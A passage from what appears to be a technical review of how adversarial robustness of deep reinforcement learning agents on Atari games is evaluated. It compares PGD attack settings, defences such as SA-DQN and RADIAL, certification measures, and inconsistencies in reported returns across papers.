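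Further training on attacked frames reduced the problem but did not remove it. When Wu and Vorobeychik continued training a bound-trained RoadRunner agent with adversarial training, its return under Multi-T at 15/255 rose from 6,350 to 25,325. PGD still had no measurable effect on the new agent, which scored 42,490 both with PGD and without an attack. The PGD results alone would therefore have shown almost no benefit from the extra training.

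### What a test with more steps can rule out

Zhang and colleagues attacked their most robust agents with both 10 and 50 steps at a budget of 1/255, and the 50-step attack did no more harm. This makes it less likely that the 10-step attack stopped too early, although the 50 steps may not have been able to change the frame any further than the 10 did. Both attacks would also fail in the same way on a network with zero gradients.

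Their action certification rates are stronger evidence, and the comparison between 10 and 50 steps adds information only about the decisions without a proof.

The defence by Qu and colleagues needs a particularly careful test because it makes gradients small on purpose. They use policy distillation, in which a student network learns to copy the actions of a trained teacher. One part of the training loss raises the probability of the teacher's action and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other actions. If the teacher's action has a probability of 0.7 and there are three others, the ideal split gives each of them 0.1. The gap between the teacher's action and the next most likely one is then 0.6, whereas it would be 0.4 if a single action had all the remaining probability.

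The other part of the loss penalises the size of the input gradient. Training never uses attacked frames. Qu and colleagues present this as an advantage, because a defence that learns from one attack may fail against another. The defence was tested with 4, 10 and 50 attack steps, and comparing the results can show whether a short attack stopped too early. If the return stayed the same at all three counts, the agent might be robust, or all three attacks might have started on the same flat patch. Random starts, or an attack that uses no gradients, would help distinguish these two explanations.

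### How researchers test image classifiers

Researchers who test image classifiers often combine many steps with several random starts. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) used 20 steps, each a quarter of the perturbation budget, from three random starts. An image counted as correctly classified only if all three attacks failed. The steps add up to five times the budget, so the attack can cross the allowed region and still change direction. The average loss levelled off before the last step, which is a better reason to stop at 20 than convention.

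Durgule trained the same small network in three ways on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. The table shows each version's accuracy on the test images, with L-infinity budgets on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | No attack | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Perturbations up to 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Perturbations up to 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

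The undefended network misclassified most images after the first PGD step, much as one step is usually enough against an undefended Atari agent. The defended networks withstood more steps. Their predictions changed early in the attack for some images, only after many steps for others, and not at all for many.

Durgule also argues that the loss during an attack measures robustness poorly, because the two defended networks ended with similar average losses (0.39 and 0.44) although their accuracies at a budget of 0.2 were 60 percentage points apart. But the losses come from attacks at a budget of 0.1, where the accuracies were 73.0 and 75.3 per cent, so similar losses are to be expected. The comparison therefore doesn't establish the claim, even if the Pong example with two "up" actions shows that the loss can mislead on Atari.

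The record of when each prediction first changes would be more useful for Atari. PGD passes through every intermediate point, so one 50-step run can show what share of an agent's decisions had changed after 1, 10 and 50 steps. If hardly any changed after the tenth step, a longer attack with the same step size would be unlikely to change many more. Measuring the return would still require separate episodes for each step count, because a changed action alters every later frame.

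Durgule used a single small network and suggests AutoAttack as a stronger test for future work. Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 as a fixed set of complementary attacks with no settings to tune, and Durgule notes that the measured robustness of many earlier models fell significantly under it. One of its attacks uses random search instead of gradients, so a flat network that blocks PGD can't block this attack the same way.

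Wu and Vorobeychik follow similar reasoning when they report the lowest of four returns. But image testers keep the most successful attack on each image, while Wu and Vorobeychik ran each attack for whole episodes and kept the lowest average. An attacker who could choose among the four perturbations at every decision might do more damage than any one attack alone. This choice is harder than it is with images, where any wrong label counts as a success, because the attacker has to know which wrong action will lose the agent the most points later in the game.

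## How does the return change as the budget grows?

An undefended DQN can lose nearly all its return at an L-infinity budget of 1/255, or one grey level. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues attacked a DQN at this budget with ten-step PGD and averaged each return over 50 episodes. The return fell from 21 to −21 on Pong, from 34 to 0 on Freeway and from 1,308 to 56 on Bank Heist. A DQN that saw attacked frames half the time during training still scored only −21, 0 and 9 on these games.

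Their own defence, SA-DQN (SA for state-adversarial), adds a penalty to the training loss. For each training frame, the penalty depends on the worst perturbation within the budget, the one that leaves the preferred action with the smallest lead over another action, or the furthest behind. The penalty shrinks as that lead grows, until the lead reaches a set margin. Finding the worst perturbation exactly is too hard, so one version of SA-DQN searches for it with PGD, while the other uses a convex relaxation, which replaces the network with a simpler one whose outputs bound the real ones. Under the same attack, the convex relaxation version scored 21 on Pong, 30 on Freeway and 1,232 on Bank Heist, almost exactly what it scored without an attack.

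### Plateau, fall and floor

As the perturbation budget grows, the return typically changes little at first, then falls steeply and levels off near the lowest score the game allows. For an undefended DQN, the steep fall happens below 1/255, so a test that starts at 1/255 measures only returns near that minimum.

The rules of the game help make the return fall steeply. Each decision has its own smallest harmful perturbation, so a larger budget lets the attacker spoil more decisions. Suppose a Pong agent hits first in every rally, its opponent misses one ball in ten, and the agent misses only when the attacker spoils its move.

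| Share of hits the attacker can spoil | Rallies the agent wins | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 21 |
| 1% | 91% | 19 |
| 10% | 47% | −2 |
| 50% | 9% | −19 |
| 100% | 0% | −21 |

Raising the share from 1 to 10 per cent lowers the agent's return by 21 points, while raising it from 50 to 100 per cent lowers it by two. A budget increase that raises the share only slightly can therefore ruin the agent's performance or make no visible difference, depending on how high the share already is.

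Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, measured the return at three budgets, again with ten-step PGD. Their defence, RADIAL, is the bound-based method described earlier. It penalises any overlap between the possible Q-values of the chosen action and those of a worse one, and weights the overlap by the difference between the two Q-values on the clean frame. With the earlier Pong values, an overlap between "up" (0.7) and "down" (−0.9) has a weight of 1.6, while one between "up" and "up with fire" (0.69) has a weight of only 0.01. RADIAL-A3C applies the same idea to action probabilities.

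The table gives average returns over 20 episodes. The three defended agents all trained for a budget of 1/255.

| Game | Agent | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | Undefended DQN | 1,326 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| | Undefended A3C | 1,109 | 1,103 | 535 | 115 |
| | SA-DQN | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,213 | 1,130 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,183 |
| | RADIAL-A3C | 1,037 | 975 | 949 | 712 |
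| RoadRunner | Undefended DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Undefended A3C | 34,420 | 31,040 | 3,025 | 350 |
| | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |
| | RADIAL-A3C | 34,825 | 31,960 | 29,920 | 31,545 |

The undefended A3C agent's return stays roughly level up to a budget of 1/255, falls around 3/255 and is near its minimum at 5/255. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest two reasons why the agent withstood small attacks. Its network contains max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest value in each small patch and may absorb many tiny changes. Its training also involved more random actions, so it may recover better from an occasional wrong move. They did not test either explanation. The closely related A2C agent in the previous section was less resistant. It lost every Pong point when an attack with an L2 budget changed pixels by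 typically about two grey levels.

On RoadRunner, SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN scored about the same at 1/255, but RADIAL-DQN scored seven times as much at 5/255. RADIAL-A3C trailed RADIAL-DQN by more than 12,000 points at 1/255 and led it by nearly 8,000 at 5/255. On Bank Heist, the undefended A3C agent beat its defended counterpart at 1/255 but fell well behind at 3/255. On Pong, every agent except the undefended DQN scored a perfect 21 at both 1/255 and 3/255. At 5/255, SA-DQN dropped to −19.8 and the undefended A3C agent to −17.9, while both RADIAL agents stayed at 21.

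### Past the training budget

In 2022, Wu and Vorobeychik tested the published SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN agents at larger budgets and reported the lowest average return from the four attacks described earlier. Both agents lost every Pong point at 10/255. On RoadRunner at the same budget, RADIAL-DQN scored 495 and SA-DQN scored 0.

Under the stronger tests, returns also began to fall at smaller budgets. On Pong at 5/255, RADIAL-DQN scored 21 under ten-step PGD but −17.7 under the 30-step version. On Bank Heist at 5/255, its return dropped from 1,183 to 582 under the stronger test, while SA-DQN's hardly changed, so RADIAL-DQN went from outscoring SA-DQN to trailing it.

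The three Pong agents from the previous section that trained from the outset on perturbations of up to 25/255 still scored only between −21 and −19.4 when attacked at that budget. Wu and Vorobeychik therefore raised the training budget in stages of 1/255. At each stage, they trained several copies of the best agent so far, kept the one with the best combination of clean and attacked returns, and started the next stage from it. A faster version skips budgets that the current agent already withstands.

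On Pong, the typical agent from either the full procedure or the version with skipping scored at least 20.9 at a budget of 25/255. Agents trained with only one copy per stage lost every point at 20/255, which means much of the benefit came from discarding failed runs. The full procedure took 66 training runs of about 12 hours each, and the version with skipping took about 19.

The next table gives the agents' Bank Heist returns, using the median of three repetitions where available. "Adversarial" agents were trained on attacked frames, and "bounds" agents were trained using RADIAL's bounds. The budget rose in stages during both kinds of training. The last agent started as the "bounds" agent in the row above and was then trained adversarially.

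| Agent | No attack | 5/255 | 10/255 | 15/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | 1,238 | 1,126 | 63 | 16 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 1,350 | 582 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial, every stage | 1,286 | 1,144 | 989 | 251 |
| Adversarial, with skipping | 1,308 | 1,096 | 664 | 587 |
| Bounds | 1,226 | 1,226 | 1,224 | 229 |
| Bounds, then adversarial | 1,215 | 1,093 | 1,011 | 962 |

The "bounds" agent scores highest at 5/255 and 10/255, then loses four fifths of its score by 15/255. The agent with further adversarial training scores about 130 points less than the "bounds" agent at 5/255 but four times as much at 15/255. RADIAL-DQN has the highest clean return but the lowest return of the six agents at every budget in the table.

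With a large enough budget, a defended agent can score lower than an undefended one. On the training levels of Jumper, a Procgen game, a RADIAL agent scored 5.4 at a budget of 10/255, compared with 3.4 for an undefended agent. At 20/255, the RADIAL agent scored 2.5 and the undefended agent scored 3.6.

### A flat curve can come from ignoring the screen

Zhang and colleagues built a toy problem with three states and two actions in which a policy that ignores its observations has a perfectly flat return curve. Without an adversary, the best policy chooses the rewarded action in every state and collects a discounted total of 100. An adversary that can disguise any state as any other makes this policy choose wrongly every time, so it collects nothing. A policy that ignores the state and flips a coin collects 50 with or without the adversary.

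Some trained agents may have settled on a similarly simple policy. An early form of RADIAL-DQN scored 21.75 on Freeway both without an attack and at budgets of 1/255, 3/255 and 5/255. As the previous section described, agents seem to earn about that much on Freeway by repeating one move. When Oikarinen and colleagues tried a stricter separation between actions, their agents scored 896 on Bank Heist and 4,870 on RoadRunner at every budget. They suspect that these agents had collapsed into a simple policy with a low reward. Dividing the attacked return by the clean return would give all three agents a perfect robustness score.

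### When a larger budget appears to do less harm

The lowest return an attacker can force cannot rise as the budget grows. Every perturbation within 10/255 is also within 20/255, so the stronger attacker can always copy the weaker one. Measured returns do sometimes rise, as in these Freeway results from Wu and Vorobeychik. The last two agents come from separate repetitions of staged training with bounds and one copy per stage.

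| Agent | No attack | 10/255 | 15/255 | 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | 30.0 | 19.3 | 19.3 | 20.0 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 33.2 | 17.1 | 13.4 | 7.9 |
| Bounds, repetition 1 | 33.8 | 11.9 | 0.2 | 13.0 |
| Bounds, repetition 3 | 33.5 | 9.7 | 11.6 | 18.0 |

SA-DQN's rise from 19.3 to 20.0 is less than two standard errors and could be chance. The rise from 0.2 to 13.0 is too large to be chance, given standard errors of 0.1 and 0.5. At 20/255, all four attacks failed to find perturbations that were still within the budget and had cut the agent's return nearly to zero at 15/255.

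The attacks probably missed them because they never tried a smaller perturbation. A single step of 0.375 pushes nearly every pixel to the edge of the allowed region, so a larger budget moves the attacked frame further from the original. At 20/255, the three attacks that use such steps left both "bounds" agents with 21 to 22 points, which is again about what an agent scores by repeating one move. The agents may choose the same action for all frames that far from anything in training.

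Oikarinen and colleagues noticed smaller rises on Freeway and on two Procgen games. They attribute these rises to the untargeted attack, which can replace an action with a better one. On the training levels of Jumper, for example, a RADIAL agent's return rises from 6.59 without an attack to 6.83 at 5/255, a difference that chance could also explain.

The return measured under an attack is only an upper bound on the worst-case return, apart from sampling error. A bound found at one budget also holds at every larger budget, so the curve can be corrected by replacing each return with the lowest one measured at that budget or any smaller one. For repetition 1, this lowers the return at 20/255 from 13.0 to 0.2, and for repetition 3 it lowers the last two returns to 9.7.

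### The action certification rate

A lower bound on the worst case requires a proof. The action certification rate counts how many of the agent's decisions have one:

1. At each decision in a test episode, compute a lower and an upper bound on every action's Q-value over all perturbations within the budget.
2. Certify the decision if the preferred action's lower bound is above the upper bounds of all other actions.
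3. Divide the number of certified decisions by the total.

The bounds always contain the true range of outputs, but they are often wider than necessary. Interval bound propagation, the method RADIAL uses in training, passes a range of possible values through the network layer by layer. Suppose a pixel lies between 0.40 and 0.42, two units each copy its value, and the next unit subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but the method treats the copies as independent and gives a range from −0.02 to 0.02. These errors build up over several layers until the ranges of different actions overlap, even where no perturbation could change the decision. A rate of zero is therefore weak evidence that an agent is vulnerable.

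The rate and an attack can lead to very different conclusions about robustness, as the two versions of SA-DQN show. Zhang and colleagues report these results at a budget of 1/255, with returns measured under ten-step PGD.

| Game | PGD version, return | PGD version, rate | Relaxation version, return | Relaxation version, rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 0 | 21.0 | 1.000 |
| Freeway | 23.7 | 0 | 30.0 | 1.000 |
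| Bank Heist | 1,006 | 0 | 1,232 | 0.984 |
| RoadRunner | 20,402 | 0 | 44,732 | 0.475 |

On Pong, the attack failed against both agents. The relaxation version's action is certified at every step of the test episodes. No perturbation within the budget could have changed its first action, so the game would have reached the same second frame, where the action is also certified, and so on to the end. Its score of 21 in those episodes is therefore guaranteed. None of the PGD version's actions are certified, so its worst-case return could be anywhere between −21 and 21. The only evidence that it is near 21 is that one attack failed.

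The guarantee for the return no longer holds after the first uncertified decision. At a certification rate of 0.984, about 16 in 1,000 decisions are open to attack, and changing one of them could lead to frames that the test never checked. Zhang and colleagues say that certifying the return is impossible for most tasks because the games and their rewards are too complex.

The rate also gives every decision equal weight, whether or not a point depends on it. In the tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, SA-DQN had a higher rate than RADIAL-DQN on Pong at 1/255 (1.000 against 0.894), but its score collapsed under ten-step PGD at 5/255 and RADIAL-DQN's did not. The Freeway agent that always scored 21.75 also had a rate of 1.000, the same rate an agent that ignores the screen would have.

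### The greedy worst-case reward

Oikarinen and colleagues proposed a measure in points instead of decisions. The greedy worst-case reward uses the same bounds but plays out a bad game:

1. At each decision, compute the bounds for every action.
2. Find the highest of all the lower bounds, and list every action whose upper bound reaches it. Only these actions could come out on top under some perturbation.
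3. Take the listed action with the lowest Q-value on the clean frame.
4. Add the reward from the game, move to the next frame and repeat until the episode ends.

Suppose that at a small budget the Q-value of "up" can range from 0.5 to 0.9, "up with fire" from 0.45 to 0.85, and "down" from −1.2 to −0.3. The highest lower bound is 0.5, and "down" is not on the list because its upper bound is below that. The procedure picks "up with fire", and the paddle still hits the ball. If a larger budget widens the range of "up" to between 0.2 and 1.2 and that of "down" to between −2.1 and 0.3, "down" joins the list. The procedure picks it, and the agent loses the point.

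This method needs only one pass through each episode and no search for perturbations, but the result can be wrong in either direction. It can be too low because the loose bounds may list actions that no real perturbation can produce, or too high because the action with the lowest Q-value now may not lead to the lowest final score. The result is certain only when the list contains a single action at every decision, and the certification rate is then also 1.

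Finding a true lower bound on the reward requires trying every sequence of listed actions. Oikarinen and colleagues call this bound the absolute worst-case reward, and it holds when both the agent and the game are deterministic. Just two listed actions at each of 80 decisions give about 10²⁴ sequences, so they compared the greedy and absolute measures only on the first 80 steps of Freeway, checking whether the agent reached its first point. At three of five budgets, the two measures agreed in every episode. At the other two, they agreed in 37 of 40 episodes, and the greedy measure overestimated the worst-case reward in the remaining three. The certification rate followed the absolute worst case less closely. This short test gives little evidence about errors that build up over a full game.

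For some agents, the greedy measure gives a far lower reward than the PGD attack. SA-DQN on RoadRunner scored 44,300 under PGD at 1/255 but had a greedy worst-case reward of 0, with 60 per cent of its decisions certified. The undefended A3C agent on Pong scored 21 under PGD and −21 on the greedy measure, the highest and lowest scores possible in the game. Either PGD missed a severe weakness in these agents or the bounds were too loose to be useful, and we can't tell which from these scores.

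### Reducing the curve to one number

The return at a single budget is easy to understand, but the Bank Heist results show how much depends on which budget is chosen. The area under the curve uses all the budgets, and dividing it by the width of the budget range gives an average return. The table below gives this average from 0 to 15/255, using straight lines between the measured points. Wu and Vorobeychik rank their agents by another score, the clean return plus the average of the three attacked returns. The last two columns give the largest tested budget at which an agent keeps at least 80 or 75 per cent of its clean return.

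| Bank Heist agent | Average return, 0 to 15/255 | Clean plus average attacked return | Keeps 80% | Keeps 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | 605 | 1,639 | 5/255 | 5/255 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 419 | 1,543 | None of the three | None of the three |
| Adversarial, every stage | 967 | 2,080 | 5/255 | 10/255 |
| Adversarial, with skipping | 902 | 2,090 | 5/255 | 5/255 |
| Bounds | 1,059 | 2,118 | 10/255 | 10/255 |
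| Bounds, then adversarial | 1,064 | 2,237 | 10/255 | 15/255 |

By area, the adversarial agent that went through every stage ranks ahead of the one that skipped stages, but by Wu and Vorobeychik's score it ranks slightly behind. Their score gives the clean return as much weight as the three attacked returns together, and the agent that skipped stages has the higher clean return. The last two agents also have almost the same area, although one has a return of 229 at 15/255 and the other 962.

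When the tested budgets are far apart, drawing straight lines between the measured returns can show the return falling at the wrong budget. For RADIAL-DQN, the line from 1,350 at a budget of 0 to 582 at 5/255 gives about 889 at 3/255. Oikarinen and colleagues measured 1,348 there, though with a weaker attack. Adding that point would raise the agent's average return from 419 to about 495.

The largest tolerated budget shows directly where the return begins to fall, but it depends on an arbitrary threshold. The last agent keeps 79 per cent of its clean return at 15/255, so lowering the threshold from 80 to 75 per cent raises its tolerated budget by half. The threshold should also be well above what an agent can earn without looking at the screen. On Freeway, SA-DQN keeps 67 per cent of its clean return at 20/255, which would pass a threshold of 60 per cent. An agent that repeats one move may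 do just as well.

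## Why can returns from different papers not be compared directly?

Two papers can both report a return "under PGD at 1/255" on the same game even though their attackers changed different inputs, used different step sizes and targeted agents of very different skill. The table lists the main settings of ten papers from 2017 to 2026, with budgets in grey levels.

| Paper | Norm | Budget in grey levels | Gradient steps | Episodes behind each return |
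|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 2017 | L-infinity, L2, L1 | 0.26, among others | 1 | 10 |
| Fischer and colleagues, 2019 | L-infinity | 1.02 | 1, 4 and 50 | 15 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | L-infinity | 1 | 10 and 50 | 50 |
| Oikarinen and colleagues, 2020 | L-infinity | 1, 3 and 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Qiaoben and colleagues, 2021 | L2 | About 1.5 to 3.6, if the budget scales with √d | 1 and 10 | 5 |
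| Tekgul and Marchal, 2021 | L-infinity | Up to 2.55 | 1 | 10 |
| Wu and Vorobeychik, 2022 | L-infinity | 5 to 25 | 1 and 30 | 20 |
| Li, Li and colleagues, 2023 | Unclear | 25.5 for FGSM, not stated for PGD | 1 and 50 | 10 |
| Luu and colleagues, 2024 | L-infinity | 3, 5 and 10, among others | 10 | 200, from ten runs |
| Mohan and colleagues, 2026 | L-infinity or L2 | None, because the inputs are not images | 1 and 10 | 120, from three seeds |

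No two rows match, and several papers omit details needed to repeat the attack. Qiaoben and colleagues give no step size, Li and colleagues give no budget for PGD, and Tekgul and Marchal's printed algorithm never clips the attacked frame to valid pixel values. Huang and colleagues show their returns only as curves.

Later work prints returns from four of these papers side by side. All four use an L-infinity budget and test on Pong, Freeway, Bank Heist and RoadRunner.

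| Setting | Fischer and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Oikarinen and colleagues | Wu and Vorobeychik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input attacked | Stack of four 84 by 84 frames | One 84 by 84 frame | One 84 by 84 frame | One 84 by 84 frame, for the agents taken from earlier papers |
| Steps in the main attack | 4 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Step size | ε/4 | "Typically" ε/K | Not stated | 0.1, value scale not stated |
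| Start | Clean input | Clean input | Not stated | Random in the single-step attacks |
| Loss | Cross-entropy | Untargeted | Untargeted | Cross-entropy |
| Figure after the ± sign | Standard deviation | Standard deviation | Standard error | Standard error |

Oikarinen and colleagues say they used the same evaluation method as Zhang and colleagues, so the details marked "not stated" in the Oikarinen column may be the same as Zhang's.

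### The reprinted scores

In their main Atari table, Zhang and colleagues list the scores of their SA-DQN beside those of the defended agent from Fischer and colleagues. They note that the older scores come from "a weaker 4-step PGD attack", while their own agents faced ten steps. The older agent might have scored lower under the ten-step attack.

Fischer and colleagues' appendix already contains the figures needed to check this. It gives the same agent's returns under 50 attack steps, the number Zhang and colleagues also used against SA-DQN. The table compares the two agents.

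| Game | Fischer agent, no attack | 4 steps | 50 steps | SA-DQN, no attack | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 19.7 | 18.1 | 18.7 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 32.9 | 32.5 | 31.8 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Bank Heist | 239 | 191 | 132 | 1,235 | 1,232 | 1,235 |
| RoadRunner | 12,107 | 5,753 | 5,147 | 44,638 | 44,732 | 44,678 |

The step count changes none of the rankings. On three games, a stronger attack could only widen SA-DQN's lead. On Freeway, the older agent leads even when the attack uses 50 steps. The extra steps have the largest effect on Bank Heist, where the return drops from 191 to 132. But with 15 episodes and standard deviations near 200, that drop is smaller than one standard error of the difference.

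Most of the gap between the two papers' returns on Bank Heist and RoadRunner exists before any attack. An undefended DQN scored 222 on Bank Heist in the 2019 paper by Fischer and colleagues, who trained for 4 million frames, and 1,308 in the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues, who trained for 6 million. The networks also received different inputs.

The returns in the two papers may also cover different parts of the game. Fischer and colleagues explain that their agents usually learn only the first level of Bank Heist and RoadRunner, and that the next episode then begins on the next level, where the agent scores close to zero. Scores that alternate between zero and twice the mean have a standard deviation equal to the mean, which is consistent with the reported 222 ± 239. If every episode in the later paper started from the first level, its returns would be higher for that reason alone.

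The older attack is weaker in some respects, but its budget is 2 per cent larger. It also covers the whole frame stack, so it can change four times as many values.

Zhang and colleagues also reprinted only one of two available columns, the one for an agent that Fischer and colleagues had attacked during training as well as in the test. Fischer and colleagues' other defended agent, which was not attacked during training, scored 9,293 on RoadRunner under a four-step attack, compared with 5,753 for the first, but did worse on the other three games.

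Oikarinen and colleagues reprint the same scores in their table, but the caption doesn't mention the four steps. They leave the cells for 3/255 and 5/255 empty because Fischer and colleagues had not released their code or agents.

### The same agents in three papers

Released agents make a better test because their weights stay the same while the attacks change. SA-DQN appears in three of the papers and RADIAL-DQN in two. A dash in the table means the paper did not test that agent at that budget.

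| Agent, game and budget | Zhang and colleagues | Oikarinen and colleagues | Wu and Vorobeychik |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN, Bank Heist, no attack | 1,235 | 1,238 | 1,238 |
| SA-DQN, Bank Heist, 1/255 | 1,232 | 1,237 | – |
| SA-DQN, Bank Heist, 5/255 | – | 1,130 | 1,126 |
| SA-DQN, RoadRunner, 1/255 | 44,732 | 44,300 | – |
| RADIAL-DQN, Bank Heist, no attack | – | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| RADIAL-DQN, Bank Heist, 5/255 | – | 1,183 | 582 |
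| RADIAL-DQN, Pong, 5/255 | – | 21.0 | −17.7 |
| Undefended DQN, Bank Heist, 1/255 | 56 | 30 | – |

Chance alone could explain the differences in returns for SA-DQN. On RoadRunner, for example, the two returns at 1/255 differ by 432 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 2,100. The weights may also differ. Oikarinen and colleagues report how long SA-DQN took to train on their own hardware, so they may have tested a retrained copy.

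The difference in the undefended DQN's returns is harder to explain. Oikarinen and colleagues credit this agent to Zhang and colleagues, and they used the released version as the starting point for RADIAL-DQN. Both papers describe ten untargeted steps at 1/255, but the returns of 56 and 30 are about seven standard errors apart. Either the released weights differ from those used for the 2020 table, or some setting in the game or the attack differs. The gap hardly matters for an agent that scores over 1,300 without an attack, but it shows that two tests described the same way can give clearly different returns.

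RADIAL-DQN's collapse on Pong is far too large to be due to chance. The number of episodes and the perturbation budget don't explain it, because both are the same in the two papers, which average 20 episodes. The clean Bank Heist scores also agree, which suggests that the agents are the same. Wu and Vorobeychik usually report the lowest return from four attacks, but they give −17.7 specifically for 30-step PGD, so that practice doesn't explain the collapse either.

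The remaining difference is the attack itself. Wu and Vorobeychik's attack took 30 steps instead of ten, and its steps were probably much longer. If Oikarinen and colleagues used steps of ε/10, each step moved a pixel by half a grey level. On the most likely reading of Wu and Vorobeychik's step size, each of their steps moved a pixel by 25.5 levels before projection. The starting points and losses may also differ. Two more runs, one with 30 short steps and one with ten long ones, could separate the effects of the two main causes, step count and step length.

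On Bank Heist, the return of 582 is the lowest of four, so the longer attack and the choice among attacks could both have contributed to the low score. Oikarinen and colleagues also report their own result at 5/255 as 1,182.5 ± 43.3 in the main table but 1,348 ± 1.7 in an appendix table. The appendix figures match their main result at 3/255, so they are probably a copying error.

Because the stronger tests hardly affected SA-DQN, no single conversion factor can translate returns from the older attack into returns from the newer one.

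### Clean scores and relative measures

In the tests by Oikarinen and colleagues on Freeway with a perturbation budget of 5/255, dividing each agent's attacked return by its clean return to adjust for differences in skill reverses the ranking of the two agents.

| Agent | No attack | 5/255 | Share of clean return kept | Share kept above 21.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | 30.0 | 27.65 | 92% | 72% |
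| RADIAL-DQN | 33.2 | 29.1 | 88% | 64% |

RADIAL-DQN scores more points under attack but keeps a smaller share of its unattacked score, because that score was higher to begin with. Someone choosing an agent to play under attack would prefer RADIAL-DQN for its score of 29.1. The share is more useful for measuring how much damage the attack did.

The last column subtracts 21.75 from both returns before dividing, since agents seem to earn about that much on Freeway by repeating one move. The correction matters most for weak agents. The undefended DQN that Fischer and colleagues attacked during training scored 21.7 on Freeway without a test-time attack and 22.5 under a four-step attack, so it kept 104 per cent of its clean return. It probably had very little skill to lose, since its clean return was almost the same as the 21.75 baseline.

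Ratios of returns also depend on where zero falls on a game's scoring scale. Pong scores run from −21 to 21. If an agent's return falls from 21 to 0, dividing the new return by the old one gives 0 per cent, although the agent is still halfway up the range. If the return falls from −10 to −20, the same division gives 200 per cent, as if the score had doubled. Subtracting the lowest possible score from both returns before dividing fixes this for Pong.

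Limits on a game's score also hide differences between attacks. On Pong, where the minimum score is −21, Fischer and colleagues' undefended DQN scored between −21 and −20.7 under attacks of one, four and 50 steps, so the Pong results don't establish whether any of the attacks was stronger. On Boxing, where scores can fall much further, it scored 7.4, −2.8 and 3.8 under the same attacks. Of the five games Fischer and colleagues used, the three later papers dropped only Boxing.

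### What the figure after the ± sign means

On RoadRunner at 1/255, SA-DQN scored 44,732 ± 8,060 in one paper and 44,300 ± 1,753 in the other. The second result looks more than four times as precise. But Zhang and colleagues print the standard deviation, which describes how much single episodes vary, while Oikarinen and colleagues print the standard error, which describes the uncertainty of the average:

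standard error = standard deviation / √(number of episodes).

The first figure is a standard deviation over 50 episodes, so its standard error is 8,060 / √50 = 1,140. The second is a standard error over 20 episodes, so its standard deviation is 1,753 × √20 = 7,840. The episodes therefore varied by almost the same amount in both papers. The first result is more precise, despite its larger reported figure, because it averages 50 episodes instead of 20.

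When every episode ends with the same score, both measures are zero, but the result is still uncertain. If an agent scores 21 in each of 20 independent Pong games, its true rate of imperfect games could still be as high as 14 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. After 50 perfect games, the limit is 6 per cent.

Even these limits assume that the episodes are independent. The emulator is deterministic, so an agent that always takes its top action repeats the same episode unless something varies, and fifty identical episodes give no more information than one. Zhang and colleagues start each episode from a random initial state, which helps, but SA-DQN still scored exactly 30 in all 50 of its Freeway episodes.

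### Which training run does the return describe?

Neither measure captures how much results vary between training runs. For simulated robots, Zhang and colleagues trained each of their DDPG agents (DDPG is a learning method for continuous actions) 11 times and reported the one with the median return under the strongest attack. They stressed that medians matter because results vary so much. On Atari, where one defended agent took them 40 to 50 hours to train, the reported spread covers only variation between episodes.

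Wu and Vorobeychik trained three Pong agents in separate runs. With a perturbation budget of 10/255, the agents' lowest returns across four attacks were 9.9, −16.9 and 18.0. A paper could summarise the method by its best run (18.0), its median run (9.9) or its average (3.7). If one paper reported the best run and another the median, two identical methods could appear to differ by about eight points.

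Authors also choose which weights from a training run to test. Fischer and colleagues played one validation episode after every ten training episodes and kept the weights that achieved the highest score in any validation episode. On Bank Heist, where scores vary between episodes by more than their average, one unusually high score can decide which weights are tested. For the agents with provable robustness, they used the final weights, so two tables in the same paper follow different selection rules.

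### Frame skip and sticky actions

The word "frame" can be ambiguous. Fischer and colleagues define a frame as one pass through the training loop, in which the agent takes one action. If each action lasts four emulator frames, their 4 million training frames correspond to 16 million emulator frames. Comparing training lengths therefore requires the frame skip as well as the frame count.

Frame skip also affects the attack. An agent that acts on every emulator frame makes 60 decisions a second instead of the usual 15, which gives an attacker more decisions to disrupt, but each wrong move lasts a quarter as long.

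Machado and colleagues recommended "sticky actions" in 2017 to make the emulator less predictable. On each emulator frame, the game has a 25 per cent chance of repeating the previous action instead of taking the new one. With a frame skip of four, the new action misses the first frame a quarter of the time, but it misses all four only 0.4 per cent of the time (0.25⁴). The main effect is therefore a short delay, which can lower an agent's clean score if it trained without delays. If the clean and attacked tests use different sticky-action settings, part of the apparent adversarial damage may come from those settings.

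### RoAd-RL

Mohan and colleagues released the RoAd-RL library in June 2026 to deal with this variation. They call robustness evaluation in reinforcement learning "fragmented" and say that the field has no widely adopted counterpart to RobustBench, a shared benchmark for image classifiers. Atari has only an informal substitute, the four games that Zhang and colleagues used. Oikarinen and colleagues kept these games for a fair comparison, although they suspected that earlier authors had picked them because they are easy for Q-learning agents.

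RoAd-RL separates the agent, the attack, the defence and the measure of success, so an experimenter can replace one without changing the others. Its default PGD attack takes ten steps of size ε/K, with an optional random start. The library computes each episode's seed as (10,007s + ℓ) mod 2³¹, where s is the experiment's seed and ℓ is the episode number, so two laboratories can run the same list of episodes.

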